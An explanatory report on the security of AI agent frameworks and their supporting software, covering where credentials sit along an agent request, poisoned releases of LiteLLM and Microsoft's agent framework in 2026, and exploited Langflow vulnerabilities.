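# The Security of AI Agent Frameworks and the Exposure of AI Companies

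## What agent frameworks do and what they can reach

An agent framework is a software library or platform for running AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file search, a database or a web browser. Companies that build on AI commonly use open-source frameworks, whose code anyone can read and copy. They often also use open-source software to route requests to models and to train and serve models.

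This saves a great deal of work but creates a security risk. An agent framework is useful only if it can reach resources such as models, files and internal services. To reach them, it needs credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a system). Anyone who gets hostile code into the framework can use those credentials too.

Some of this software also runs next to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so the research institute RAND has proposed a scale of security levels for protecting them. In this report, an AI lab is a company that trains frontier models and holds their weights. A deployer is an organisation that builds products or internal tools on its own models or another company's. A deployer that rents all its models has no weights to lose, but it still has keys, customer data and source code.

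### The parts of a typical system

An agent framework connects a model to tools. LangGraph, from the company LangChain, is a popular one. A developer sets out the steps of a task and the available tools. The framework keeps a record of what has happened, sends it to a model, reads the reply, runs whichever tool the reply calls for, and repeats this until the task is done. LangChain also publishes an older framework under its own name and many add-ons that connect to outside services. The *LangChain* page on PyPI, the main Python package store, lists 120 projects under the company's account.

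A model gateway, such as the open-source LiteLLM, routes requests to many model providers, so it holds the API keys for all of them. Applications send requests to the gateway in one format, which lets a company switch providers without rewriting its applications.

A tool server gives agents access to an outside capability or data source. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI lab Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents MCP as a single protocol to replace the separate connectors for each data source. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) uses the term "host" for the application that runs the agent, which opens one client for each server it connects to. A server can be a program on the same computer or a remote service. One simple server, the Filesystem Server, lets a model read and change files in folders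 the user picks.

A serving engine loads a model's weights into memory and computes its replies. vLLM, a common open-source engine, began on single machines, and its developers are now extending it to large deployments, according to IBM Research.

A training scheduler divides a research cluster's machines among its users. According to SchedMD's *Overview*, one such scheduler, Slurm, allocates machines to users for a period of time, starts and monitors the work on them, and manages the queue of waiting work.

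### One request and the credentials along its path

Suppose an employee of a deployer asks the company's internal assistant which supplier contracts expire this quarter. The contracts are in a folder on the employee's computer, where the assistant also runs.

The question goes first to the agent framework, which adds it to the conversation and prepares a request to a model. To send the request, the framework needs a credential for the gateway. In LiteLLM, this is a "virtual key", which administrators give to applications and colleagues instead of the providers' own keys, according to LiteLLM's *Quickstart*. Each virtual key can have its own budget and list of permitted models, which would limit what a thief could do with a stolen key. The framework may also hold tokens for remote tool servers, because MCP clients store the tokens they use, according to Model Context Protocol guidance on token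 theft.

The gateway checks the virtual key, picks the provider and forwards the request with that provider's real key, so it needs a working key for every provider the company uses. LiteLLM can store these provider keys in a database, encrypted with a dedicated key, and a separate master key gives full administrative control. The encryption helps if somebody steals only the database, but much less if hostile code runs inside the gateway, because the gateway has to decrypt the keys to use them. Prompts and replies also pass through the gateway, so it is probably the most rewarding stop on this path for a thief who wants credentials.

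If an outside provider runs the model, the request now leaves the company. If the company serves the model itself, the request goes to an engine such as vLLM. The engine needs few credentials. Red Hat's instructions for starting a vLLM server, for example, pass it a token for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. But the engine does hold the model's weights, and its developers leave much of the protection to the surrounding network. According to vLLM's *Security* page, traffic between the machines of a larger deployment is insecure by default, and operators must put those machines on an isolated network. Some of the engine's control functions can also change the weights of a running model, so someone who controls the engine can alter the model as well as query it.

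Before answering, the model first replies with the name of a tool and an input for it, in this case a search of the contracts folder. The framework passes this instruction to the Filesystem Server, which opens the files, so the model does not run the search itself.

MCP is designed so that the full conversation stays with the host and each server receives only the context it needs. This limits the information a tool server receives through the protocol, but not what the server can do on the machine where it runs. Model Context Protocol's setup guide warns that the Filesystem Server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can perform any file operation the user could. The list of permitted folders restricts the server only as long as the server's own code is not malicious.

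If the contracts had been in an online document store, a remote tool server would have needed a token for that store. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from accepting tokens meant for another service, partly so that an attacker who breaks into one service cannot reuse its tokens at another.

The framework receives the search results, adds them to the conversation, and sends everything through the gateway again. This time the model's reply is a list of contracts, which the framework shows to the employee. A longer task may repeat this loop many times, with a different tool each time.

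### Where the code runs

How close this software is to the weights depends mostly on where it runs. The table shows the usual arrangement, inferred from what each kind of software has to do. Arrangements vary between companies, and few publish their network plans.

| Place | What typically runs there | Credentials within reach | Usual distance from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | Frameworks under development, coding agents, local tool servers | The developer's logins to source code, cloud accounts and internal services | No frontier weights on the machine; one or more further logins away |
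| Release pipeline | Builds, tests, security scanners | Keys for signing, publishing and deploying software | No weights, but its output may later run beside them |
| Production server | Frameworks, gateways, remote tool servers, serving engines | Provider keys, database passwords, service tokens | A gateway reaches the model only through requests and replies; a serving engine has the weights in memory |
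| Research cluster | Schedulers, training code and its dependencies | Keys to stores of data and saved models | Training jobs read and write the weights directly |

The last column hardly matters for a deployer that rents its models, because the weights are stored on the provider's machines and nothing in the deployer's own systems can read them.

The release pipeline, or CI/CD, is the automated system that builds, tests, signs and publishes software. It can move new code to a production server within a day. Attackers value it even though it holds no model weights and often no customer data. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, describes a common pattern in which attackers compromise one project, look for the credentials it uses to publish, and use them to spread malicious code to other projects.

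Distance gives the least protection on a research cluster. Every machine in a Slurm cluster runs a small program that waits for work, executes it and reports back. SchedMD compares this program to a remote shell, which runs commands on a distant computer. Ray, another open-source system for spreading work over many machines, "faithfully executes code that is passed to it", according to its *Security* page, and does not try to isolate the jobs on a cluster from each other. Operators who want isolation have to run separate clusters. Since version 2.52, Ray has offered token authentication, which its developers describe as an addition to a closed network, not a replacement for one. A hostile package in one small experiment could therefore put at risk anything else on the same cluster.

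### Why installing a package means running a stranger's code

Outside code reaches all of these places through ordinary installation. A developer who wants LangChain runs one command, and an installer fetches it from a package registry, a public collection of software. Python's registry is PyPI and its usual installer is pip; JavaScript's registry and installer are both called npm. The installer also fetches the other packages LangChain needs, and whatever those packages need.

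A dependency is outside code that a program needs. It is direct if the developer chose it and indirect if another dependency pulled it in. These chains can be long, and *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Log4j, a Java component whose serious flaw set off a scramble for repairs across the software industry. Log4j was sometimes twelve layers down, where few of the affected companies would have thought to look. AI software has the same structure. Daniel Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, a count reported in *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026), so a company can run LiteLLM's code without anyone there having chosen it.

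A package's developers write its source code, a release pipeline turns that code into a package, often using other dependencies, and a registry distributes it. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter the code, the build system, the dependencies or the registry's copy. The person who installs the package sees only its name and version number.

Installing a package can then run its code immediately. According to pip's *Secure installs* page, pip by default makes no checks against remote tampering, and installing "involves running arbitrary code from distributions" (the files that contain packages). Python has two package formats, source and binary, and only source packages can run their own scripts during installation, as *Use “pip install” safely* explains. Until version 12, released in July 2026, JavaScript's package manager, npm, ran dependencies' install scripts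 automatically. It now runs them only if the project has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

These changes remove the earliest opportunity for hostile code to run, but it can still run when someone uses the package, and sometimes even when no one does. Attackers put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM releases twice in 2026, and the October version ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM, as Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

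A package written by a stranger runs with the permissions of whoever started the program. An ordinary operating system does not distinguish between the developer's own code and code from indirect dependencies, so if the developer's account can open a file of cloud keys, every package in the program can too. Ray's guide to token authentication advises users to keep login tokens in a file because other code can read environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts. This is sensible, but hostile code running under the same account could usually read the file as well.

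In a survey by pip's developers, 51% of users said that the security of the software they install matters to them, but fewer than 7% audited its code, according to pip's summary of the research. A large project can have hundreds of indirect dependencies, so auditing them all seems impractical.

### How many companies run this software

PyPI recorded 159.0 million downloads of LangChain, 97.0 million of LiteLLM and 61.4 million of LangGraph in a thirty-day period ending in November 2026, according to the *langchain*, *litellm* and *langgraph* pages on pepy, a website that tracks Python packages.

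LangChain has fewer users than its 159 million downloads, because machines cause a large share of them. A release pipeline that builds a product fifty times a day may download the same package fifty times, and PyPI Stats, another tracking site, includes such traffic in all its figures. Dependencies inflate the numbers further. pepy's *langchain-core* page shows 158.0 million downloads for a component that LangChain needs, almost as many as for LangChain itself, as one would expect if most copies of the component are downloaded automatically as a dependency.

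Other errors lower the count. Installers reuse local copies, and many companies run a private mirror that downloads a package once and then serves it to the whole staff. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls the counts "highly inaccurate" for reasons like these. EuroSciPy's *PyPI in the face* reports that the maintainers of scikit-learn, a widely used statistics library, came across a package that fails on installation but still gets 50,000 downloads a day. LangChain's third most downloaded release over the last quarter was 0.1.11, far behind the current 1.4 series. The most likely explanation seems to be automated systems that nobody has updated.

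Download counts are more useful for estimating how quickly a release could spread. LiteLLM averages about 135,000 downloads an hour, so a bad release could reach many machines before anyone noticed it.

The counts do not show which companies own those machines, and AI labs publish little about the frameworks they run internally. NVIDIA, which acquired SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, says that foundation model developers use Slurm for training and serving, but does not name them. LiteLLM's project description lists Google's and OpenAI's agent toolkits among its adopters, but these are products for outside developers, so the listing is weak evidence of what either company runs internally. Outsiders have to infer much of the labs' exposure from how the software works, the incidents companies disclose, and what the labs promise about their own security.

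For any company that runs such software, the risk depends on the ways hostile code can get in, what it can reach once inside, and what stops it.

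## How poisoned releases reached users of agent frameworks

A poisoned release is a version of a genuine package to which an attacker has added hostile code. It has the right name, is on the right download page and usually still works normally. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages instead, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Some of these have names that closely resemble a popular package's, and developers can often avoid them by checking the name, but that check doesn't help against a poisoned release.

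Attackers published poisoned releases of LiteLLM in March and October 2026, and of Microsoft's agent framework that November. They gained access in different ways, but what happened next was much the same each time.

### The usual sequence

To publish under a project's name, an attacker needs a credential, such as a registry token or a login that controls the project's release pipeline. According to PyPI, attackers commonly get these credentials from projects with weak protection around their code and release process, and from developers who have already installed another poisoned release.

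The attacker then publishes a version with a higher number than the latest genuine one. The registry accepts it because the credential is valid. PyPI relies mainly on security researchers and users to report malware after publication, so for a while the malicious version is the newest one available.

Many installations of a poisoned release involve no human decision. An installer given only a package's name normally fetches the latest version, and a release pipeline may do this every time it builds a product. Pinning, which means fixing a dependency to one exact version, prevents this.

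Once the hostile code runs, it searches the machine for credentials and sends them to the attacker. Some machines hold more credentials than others, and a model gateway holds especially many.

The attacker can use these credentials to access other systems. They can exploit a cloud account for money immediately, or use a stolen publishing token to poison another package, which starts the sequence again. PyPI expects this cycle to continue for as long as it yields credentials.

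### LiteLLM in March: a compromised security scanner

Trivy is an open-source scanner that checks software for known security flaws. Many projects run it automatically in their release pipelines, as LiteLLM did. Although a scanner's job is only to inspect code, it runs inside the pipeline and can reach the credentials there.

According to the internet company Akamai, a group that calls itself TeamPCP exploited a misconfigured workflow to steal an access token from the Trivy project. About three weeks later, on 19 March 2026, the group used the token to alter 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made component that runs the scanner in a pipeline. A tag is a label that points to one version of the code, and anyone with enough access to the repository can point it to a different one. Pipelines set to use a familiar version of the scanner therefore received hostile code.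 BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* puts the count at 75 of 76 tags and adds that the group also published a poisoned version of Trivy itself. On either count, almost every pipeline that ran the component during the attack could have had its credentials stolen.

Attackers stole a PyPI publishing token from LiteLLM's pipeline. PyPI attributes the theft to the Trivy scanner without reservation. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the university METU, reproduces an early statement in which LiteLLM says only that it "believes" the scanner was the origin.

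On 24 March, TeamPCP used the token to publish two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC, according to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*. Datadog Security Labs stressed that these were releases of the real project, not lookalikes. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that the code collected cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers.

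The second version had an additional way of starting itself, which contained a bug that made the malware launch copies of itself until the machine crashed. Researchers at the company FutureSearch investigated one such crash and identified the compromise at 11:48. According to Integrity360, the attackers tried to slow the response by flooding the public discussion of the incident on GitHub with automated messages and using hijacked maintainer accounts to close it.

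#### How long the March releases were online

Accounts of the exposure time differ. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), states that the packages were live for about 40 minutes. According to PyPI, they were quarantined 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload, and the first user report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

PyPI's figure is much more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and has the records. The shorter figure also conflicts with the rest of the timeline. Forty minutes after the first upload was 11:19, about half an hour before FutureSearch identified the problem. If counted from the first upload, PyPI's first report would fall at about 11:58, ten minutes after FutureSearch's discovery.

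#### How many users the March releases reached

Users downloaded the poisoned versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute during the attack. LiteLLM normally had 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. Nearly all the poisoned downloads probably came from systems that took whatever version was newest, so PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were not pinned to a specific version.

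The remaining installations specified an older version and were safe. LiteLLM said that customers who ran its official Docker image, which packages the gateway with its dependencies, were not affected because the image is built with fixed versions of those dependencies.

The number of victims is harder to establish than the number of downloads, because pipelines download packages repeatedly and some machines may have held nothing of value. In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations and affected about 434,000 pipelines (Willing, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach*). The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's download count. Private mirrors could explain part of the difference, but CloudSEK may also have counted pipelines that used LiteLLM without ever running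 a poisoned version. Its figures therefore seem more useful as an upper limit than as a count of thefts.

#### What LiteLLM changed after March

TeamPCP soon moved on to Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, which it poisoned on 27 March. The poisoned versions stayed online for 3 hours and 42 minutes. LiteLLM paused releases, and on 30 March it published a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026). Martin reported that Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

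LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which gives the pipeline a short-lived token for each release. The project had previously kept a long-lived publishing token, which a thief could use weeks after stealing it. The change protects well against the kind of theft that happened in March, but much less against an attacker who controls the pipeline itself, because the pipeline can obtain a valid token whenever it publishes.

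### LiteLLM in October: an agent platform with an owner's token

In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026), Jensen, LiteLLM's director of security, and Wang, one of its engineers, trace the second attack to a configuration file that the company published in a public repository on 27 May. The company had not noticed that the file contained the master key to its own installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an open-source tool for running agents. It soon discovered the mistake, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation. But it never revoked the master key, so anyone who had copied it could still use it.

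The agent platform was an experimental project. Its agents ran in the cloud and proposed changes to code on GitHub, so the platform needed a GitHub token. LiteLLM gave it an unrestricted token from the account that owned the company's whole GitHub organisation, instead of creating a separate account with limited permissions.

On 10 October, more than four months after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the agent platform and took this token, which gave them an owner's control over every LiteLLM repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but it exempts this kind of token.

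The attacker used the new access to steal more credentials. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that within minutes, late that evening UTC, brief automated jobs in two internal repositories had copied out the secrets available to the pipeline. The attacker then deleted the records of both jobs. The stolen secrets included the tokens of two engineers with maintainer privileges and tokens for several other internal systems, where the attacker searched mainly for keys to model providers.

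#### The hijacked release

For the release, the attacker wanted LiteLLM's pipeline to take its code from a lookalike repository. The attacker first submitted an ordinary proposal to change the pipeline's settings but could not get the required approvals. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly.

Publishing normally required one more approval, from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had temporarily relaxed this rule to release fixes more often, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

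Jensen and Wang point out that even without this unlucky timing, anyone with an owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule. They think the attacker used separate identities mainly to leave less conspicuous traces in the logs.

LiteLLM's official pipeline then built, signed and published the hostile version. The day went as follows, according to The Hacker News, Jensen and Wang, and Martin:

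| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and redirects the release pipeline |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Docker images of the same version appear |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the pipeline's records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
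| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines it |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is trying out stolen cloud credentials |

The package was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. The Docker images stayed up for more than two and a half hours, partly because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, reports that during that time the tags many users follow to get the current version also pointed to malicious images.

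#### What the October release took

The malware collected cloud credentials, pipeline secrets, browser passwords and tokens for AI coding tools, and installed a backdoor. For a company that ran LiteLLM as its gateway, the worst loss was probably its API keys for model providers, which the malware took from the gateway's database. A thief with those keys can run models at the victim's expense without accessing the victim's servers again.

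Martin reported that the cloud security company Wiz put the number of downloads of the hostile version at about 49,000. PyPI's spring rate of roughly 1,700 a minute implies about 177,000 downloads of all LiteLLM versions while the hostile one was on PyPI, so the poisoned share was a little over a quarter. Using November's higher rate, the share would be about a fifth. In March, it was nearly half. The share may have fallen because more users had started to pin their dependencies or delay updates after the first attack. The comparison is rough because Wiz and PyPI may have counted differently, and neither figure shows how many copies came from private mirrors or how many people used the Docker images.

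Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz recognised this as "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services at the owners' expense. A company that installed the release at lunchtime in Europe therefore had only until late afternoon to replace its keys. When Martin reported on 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

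LiteLLM said that customers using its private enterprise release were not affected. To contain the attack, it removed all but one trusted account from its GitHub organisation and assumed that the attacker had every key the company owned. It then began revoking all of them, including those with no sign of theft.

### Microsoft's agent framework in November

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents and the successor to two earlier Microsoft projects, Semantic Kernel and AutoGen. Its Python package, agent-framework, has about 190,000 downloads a month, far fewer than LiteLLM.

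On 17 November an attacker published a poisoned version at 20:35 UTC, and PyPI quarantined it at 21:06, according to KIberblick's *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (2026). The attacker uploaded another at 21:08, which stayed up until 21:16. Together, the two releases were available for about 39 minutes. Some accounts give 45 minutes, counting from the first upload to a slightly later estimate of the final removal.

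The second upload is more worrying than the first. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that it showed the attacker could still publish after the first release was removed. The new version also hid the same malware under different file names, so a company that searched its machines only for traces of the first release would have missed it.

The malware ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the framework, and it left the framework working normally. Its main targets were Microsoft's Azure cloud and the pipelines connected to it. According to Wiz's analysis in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), the malware collected passwords and keys from files, the settings of other running programs, and tokens for Hugging Face. It also requested new short-lived tokens from Azure. Cloud services issue these tokens to software so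 that companies do not have to store permanent passwords on the machine, but hostile code in a pipeline can request them just as the pipeline's own code can.

At least some of these requests probably failed. According to KBY Technologies, the security company JFrog found an error in the malware's request to Azure's pipeline service, and researchers had not confirmed that Azure issued any token.

#### At most 50 submissions

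The damage was limited because the attacker had the malware send its results to a free website for inspecting test messages, which caps how many it stores. Wiz confirmed that the attacker's page had captured at most 50 submissions.

Nobody has published the number of installations. Read gives the package's normal traffic as about 41,000 downloads a week, which would be about 160 downloads of all versions in 39 minutes. Fifty submissions would be plausible at that scale. They may come from fewer than 50 machines, because the malware could run and report again each time Python started. Each submission could still contain working credentials for a company's cloud account or release pipeline.

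#### What Microsoft has disclosed

The cause was unconfirmed when Wiz first reported the attack. Microsoft's repository contained neither the hostile code nor a release matching the first poisoned version. That version came in one file format and relied on the old version of the framework's core package, whereas genuine releases came in two formats alongside a new version of the core. Wiz concluded that someone might have built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI.

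Earlier in 2026, an attacker had used stolen publishing credentials to upload three malicious versions of another official Microsoft package, durabletask, bypassing Microsoft's pipeline, according to the security company StepSecurity. Wiz mentioned that incident but had not found a link to this one.

Microsoft told The Register, a technology news site, that it had made some repositories private while it investigated "malicious content". The Register suggested that someone had gained access to an administrator's GitHub account, but nobody else had confirmed this. On 22 November, KBY Technologies wrote that Microsoft had still not explained how the attacker was able to publish. Three days later, in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) apologised on Microsoft's behalf for the repository's temporary unavailability and called it a necessary precaution.

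A stolen PyPI token would be enough to explain the uploads. But closing the repository for days was a drastic response to a stolen token alone, which suggests that Microsoft at least considered a wider intrusion. If there was one, the case may resemble LiteLLM's in October more than the first analyses implied.

### The three cases side by side

| | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Microsoft agent-framework, November |
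|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Trivy, a security scanner in the release pipeline | The company's own agent platform | Unconfirmed; signs of a direct upload to PyPI |
| Time online | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 44 min on PyPI; about 2 h 34 min as Docker images | About 39 min across two releases |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 | Unknown; at most 50 captured submissions |
| What the malware collected | Cloud credentials, login keys, Kubernetes secrets | Similar, plus browser passwords and model providers' keys | Mainly Azure and pipeline credentials, plus AI service tokens |
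| Who noticed | FutureSearch, after a machine crashed | A researcher at Upwind | Outside security firms; accounts do not agree on a first finder |
| Root cause | A long-lived publishing token within the scanner's reach | A leaked master key that LiteLLM never revoked, and an unrestricted owner's token behind it | No public explanation as of 22 November |

The poisoned releases stayed online for less time with each attack. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and luck played a part, since FutureSearch might have taken much longer to find the malware in March if the malware had not crashed a machine. But security firms now watch popular packages closely, and Wiz published its analysis of the Microsoft releases within 90 minutes of the first upload. A company could have avoided all three attacks by setting a minimum release age of one day, which means waiting a day before installing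 any new version.

In both LiteLLM attacks, outsiders found the hostile release before the company did. In October, LiteLLM learned of the release almost an hour after Machluf reported it. A release that comes from the official pipeline with the usual approvals looks normal to the people who run the pipeline, so customers probably cannot count on a small supplier to give the first warning, especially outside working hours.

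The scale of an attack depended heavily on the package's popularity. LiteLLM's poisoned versions were downloaded more times in a few minutes than the Microsoft package would normally be in the whole time its poisoned versions were online. For any one company, though, the size of the attack matters less than what the affected machine could reach. The March campaign spread from Trivy to LiteLLM through a single release pipeline that had the right publishing token.

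### How much the agent platform's token mattered

The agent platform mattered in the October attack because of the token stored in it. An ordinary web application with the same token would have been just as useful to the attacker. The attack did not depend on fooling an AI agent, and neither Jensen and Wang nor The Hacker News mentions any misbehaviour by a model.

Agent platforms are nevertheless especially likely to hold such tokens. An agent that proposes changes to code must be able to write to a repository. Working out the minimum permissions for each task takes effort, and a developer trying out a new tool can get it working immediately by letting it use their own login. LiteLLM's platform was experimental, but its token gave control over the software that thousands of other projects and companies install.

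A narrower token, one that could propose changes but not alter a repository's protections, would probably have stopped this release. The release repository's restrictions blocked the attacker's attempt to use the normal approval process, and they failed only because the stolen token belonged to an owner who could switch them off.

It might not have prevented all the damage. The attacker obtained the engineers' tokens by adding code to side branches and having the pipeline run it. A token that lets an agent submit code could allow the same attack, depending on its permissions. A company that gives an agent such a token would also need to keep powerful credentials out of jobs that run unreviewed code.

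Revoking the master key in May would have been simpler than either measure. LiteLLM had found the leak and marked the key for revocation, and it then had more than four months in which a routine check of unfinished security work could have blocked the attacker's access. LiteLLM had rebuilt its release pipeline after March, but later acknowledged that this hardening had not prevented the second attack. The attacker began in an experimental tool that was outside the pipeline and still accepted a forgotten key.

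## Security flaws in agent, serving and training software

Attackers can also break into this software without changing it, by exploiting its developers' mistakes. While a poisoned release harms the people who install it during the hours it is online, an accidental flaw can go unnoticed in every version for years. The flaw becomes most dangerous once someone discloses it publicly, because attackers can then look for companies that have not yet updated.

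Checking a package's signature or hash does not reveal these flaws, because the flawed code is what the developers meant to publish. The fixes come in newer versions, so a company that delays all updates to avoid poisoned releases also delays the fixes.

### Four common kinds of flaw

Most of the flaws below belong to one of four kinds, all of which were familiar from ordinary web software long before AI agents.

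The most serious flaw is code execution without login. A server runs code it receives over the network without checking who sent it, so anyone who can reach the server can control it.

Unsafe deserialisation, the unsafe loading of stored objects, can have the same result. Programs often save an object, such as a conversation or a trained model, as a string of bytes and rebuild it later. Some formats let those bytes include instructions that run during the rebuilding, so whoever supplies the bytes can run code.

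Path traversal means reading files outside the permitted folder. A program that serves files from one folder has to check that each requested file is in that folder. If the check is missing or faulty, a visitor can read other files on the machine, including ones that contain keys.

Database injection (or SQL injection, after the usual database language) happens when a program mixes a user's input into a database command. The input can then change what the command does, and the database may reveal or alter records the user has no right to see.

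Path traversal and database injection flaws often expose only data, which can include credentials. Some path traversal flaws also let an attacker write files, which can be enough to take over the machine. Attackers can sometimes combine a path traversal or database injection flaw with another flaw to run code.

### Langflow, the most heavily documented case

Langflow is IBM's open-source visual tool for building agents. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, an analysis by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity for the security company VulnCheck, lists twelve Langflow flaws that attackers had exploited by August 2026. Before 2026, there was evidence of exploitation for only one of them. Attackers began exploiting a thirteenth at the start of September, as Arghire reported in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026).

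The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publicly lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. Six of the thirteen flaws were on that list at the end of October. The table gives VulnCheck's dates for both lists.

| Flaw | What it allows | VulnCheck lists it as exploited | CISA adds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Running code without login | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
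| CVE-2026-33017 | Running code without login | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Taking over the server, because it accepts requests from the wrong origin | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Running workflows that belong to another user | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Making Langflow use functions from an untrusted source | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
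| CVE-2026-9198 | Running code of the attacker's choice | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 |

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* shows that Langflow's first entry, CVE-2025-3248, was added on 5 May 2025, and that the July 2026 entry was its fourth. Press accounts disagree about which entry came first, and *30 Days of Agent CVEs* (Callahan, 2026) wrongly describes the July listing as the first for Langflow and for any AI agent platform. Other records agree with the table on the entries in between. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, reproduces the March entry, and The Hacker News (2026) reported the one in May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026) confirms the July date.

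The entries in CISA's catalogue are reliable, but CISA can be slow to add them. It added CVE-2026-0770 more than five months after VulnCheck did, and seven of the thirteen flaws were still missing in late October. VulnCheck sells early warnings, so it benefits from looking faster than the government, but another company, CrowdSec, separately recorded attempts to exploit one of the missing flaws. A company that waits for a CISA listing before updating Langflow will therefore often be late.

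#### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

The Langflow flaw CVE-2026-33017 became public on 17 March 2026. Decoy servers run by the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it within 20 hours and the first theft of data shortly before hour 25, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours*. CISA gave US federal agencies until 8 April to fix the flaw, three weeks after the first theft.

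Three days after that disclosure, GitHub published an advisory on a different Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33497. It let anyone read files outside the permitted folder, including the key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens, and an attacker with that key could pose as an administrator. According to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), little happened until July, when someone added a ready-made test for the flaw to a public scanning tool. CrowdSec saw its first attempt to exploit the flaw on 19 August, about five months after the advisory, and counted 275 internet addresses making such attempts by the end of the month. It could not confirm that any attempt succeeded.

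Both flaws were serious and neither required a login, so a company probably could not have predicted which one attackers would use first. It is safer to plan for attackers to exploit such flaws as quickly as they did the faster of these two. In a June 2026 directive quoted by Callahan, CISA warned that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch and its exploitation.

Old flaws also remain useful to attackers. VulnCheck first listed one with a 2024 number as exploited in August 2026.

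#### What the attackers wanted

VulnCheck also ran real, vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys. One attacker got into a decoy eight days after it went online, installed remote-control tools, and ten days later ran a program that collected credentials. Another broke into a different decoy in April and started mining cryptocurrency on it in late May. In June this attacker switched off the machine's audit log and used the machine to scan for more targets.

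Reiter and colleagues conclude that both were after money. The first probably wanted credentials that would open other systems in the same company. That fits an attack Sysdig observed from 25 June, in which the intruder combined two Langflow flaws to collect keys for language models and Amazon's cloud service. The poisoned LiteLLM releases collected much the same credentials.

#### How many Langflow servers are open to attack

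In June, VentureBeat published *7,000 Langflow servers are under attack*. In August, VulnCheck could see only "hundreds" of Langflow hosts that were still active and vulnerable. The figures probably measure different things, since a server can be reachable from the internet but run a patched version. Some owners may also have updated or disconnected their servers over the summer. VulnCheck's figure is the better guide to how many servers attackers could have broken into in August, although each new flaw can raise it again.

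On 28 October, IBM announced four more flaws in Langflow, two of which a remote attacker could use without an account. They affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Six days before the announcement, Langflow's developers had released both 1.13.0, which fixed the flaws, and 1.12.8, which did not. Users who chose the smaller update therefore stayed vulnerable. Neither of the two critical flaws was in CISA's catalogue as of 30 October.

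### LangChain and LangGraph

LangChain and LangGraph have far more downloads than most agent software, and researchers have found serious flaws in both. In March 2026, The Hacker News (2026) described three, each of a different kind:

- LangChain could be tricked into reading arbitrary files when it loaded a prompt template (CVE-2026-34070).
- LangChain could mistake ordinary user data for one of its own stored objects, and reveal API keys and other secrets as a result (CVE-2025-68664).
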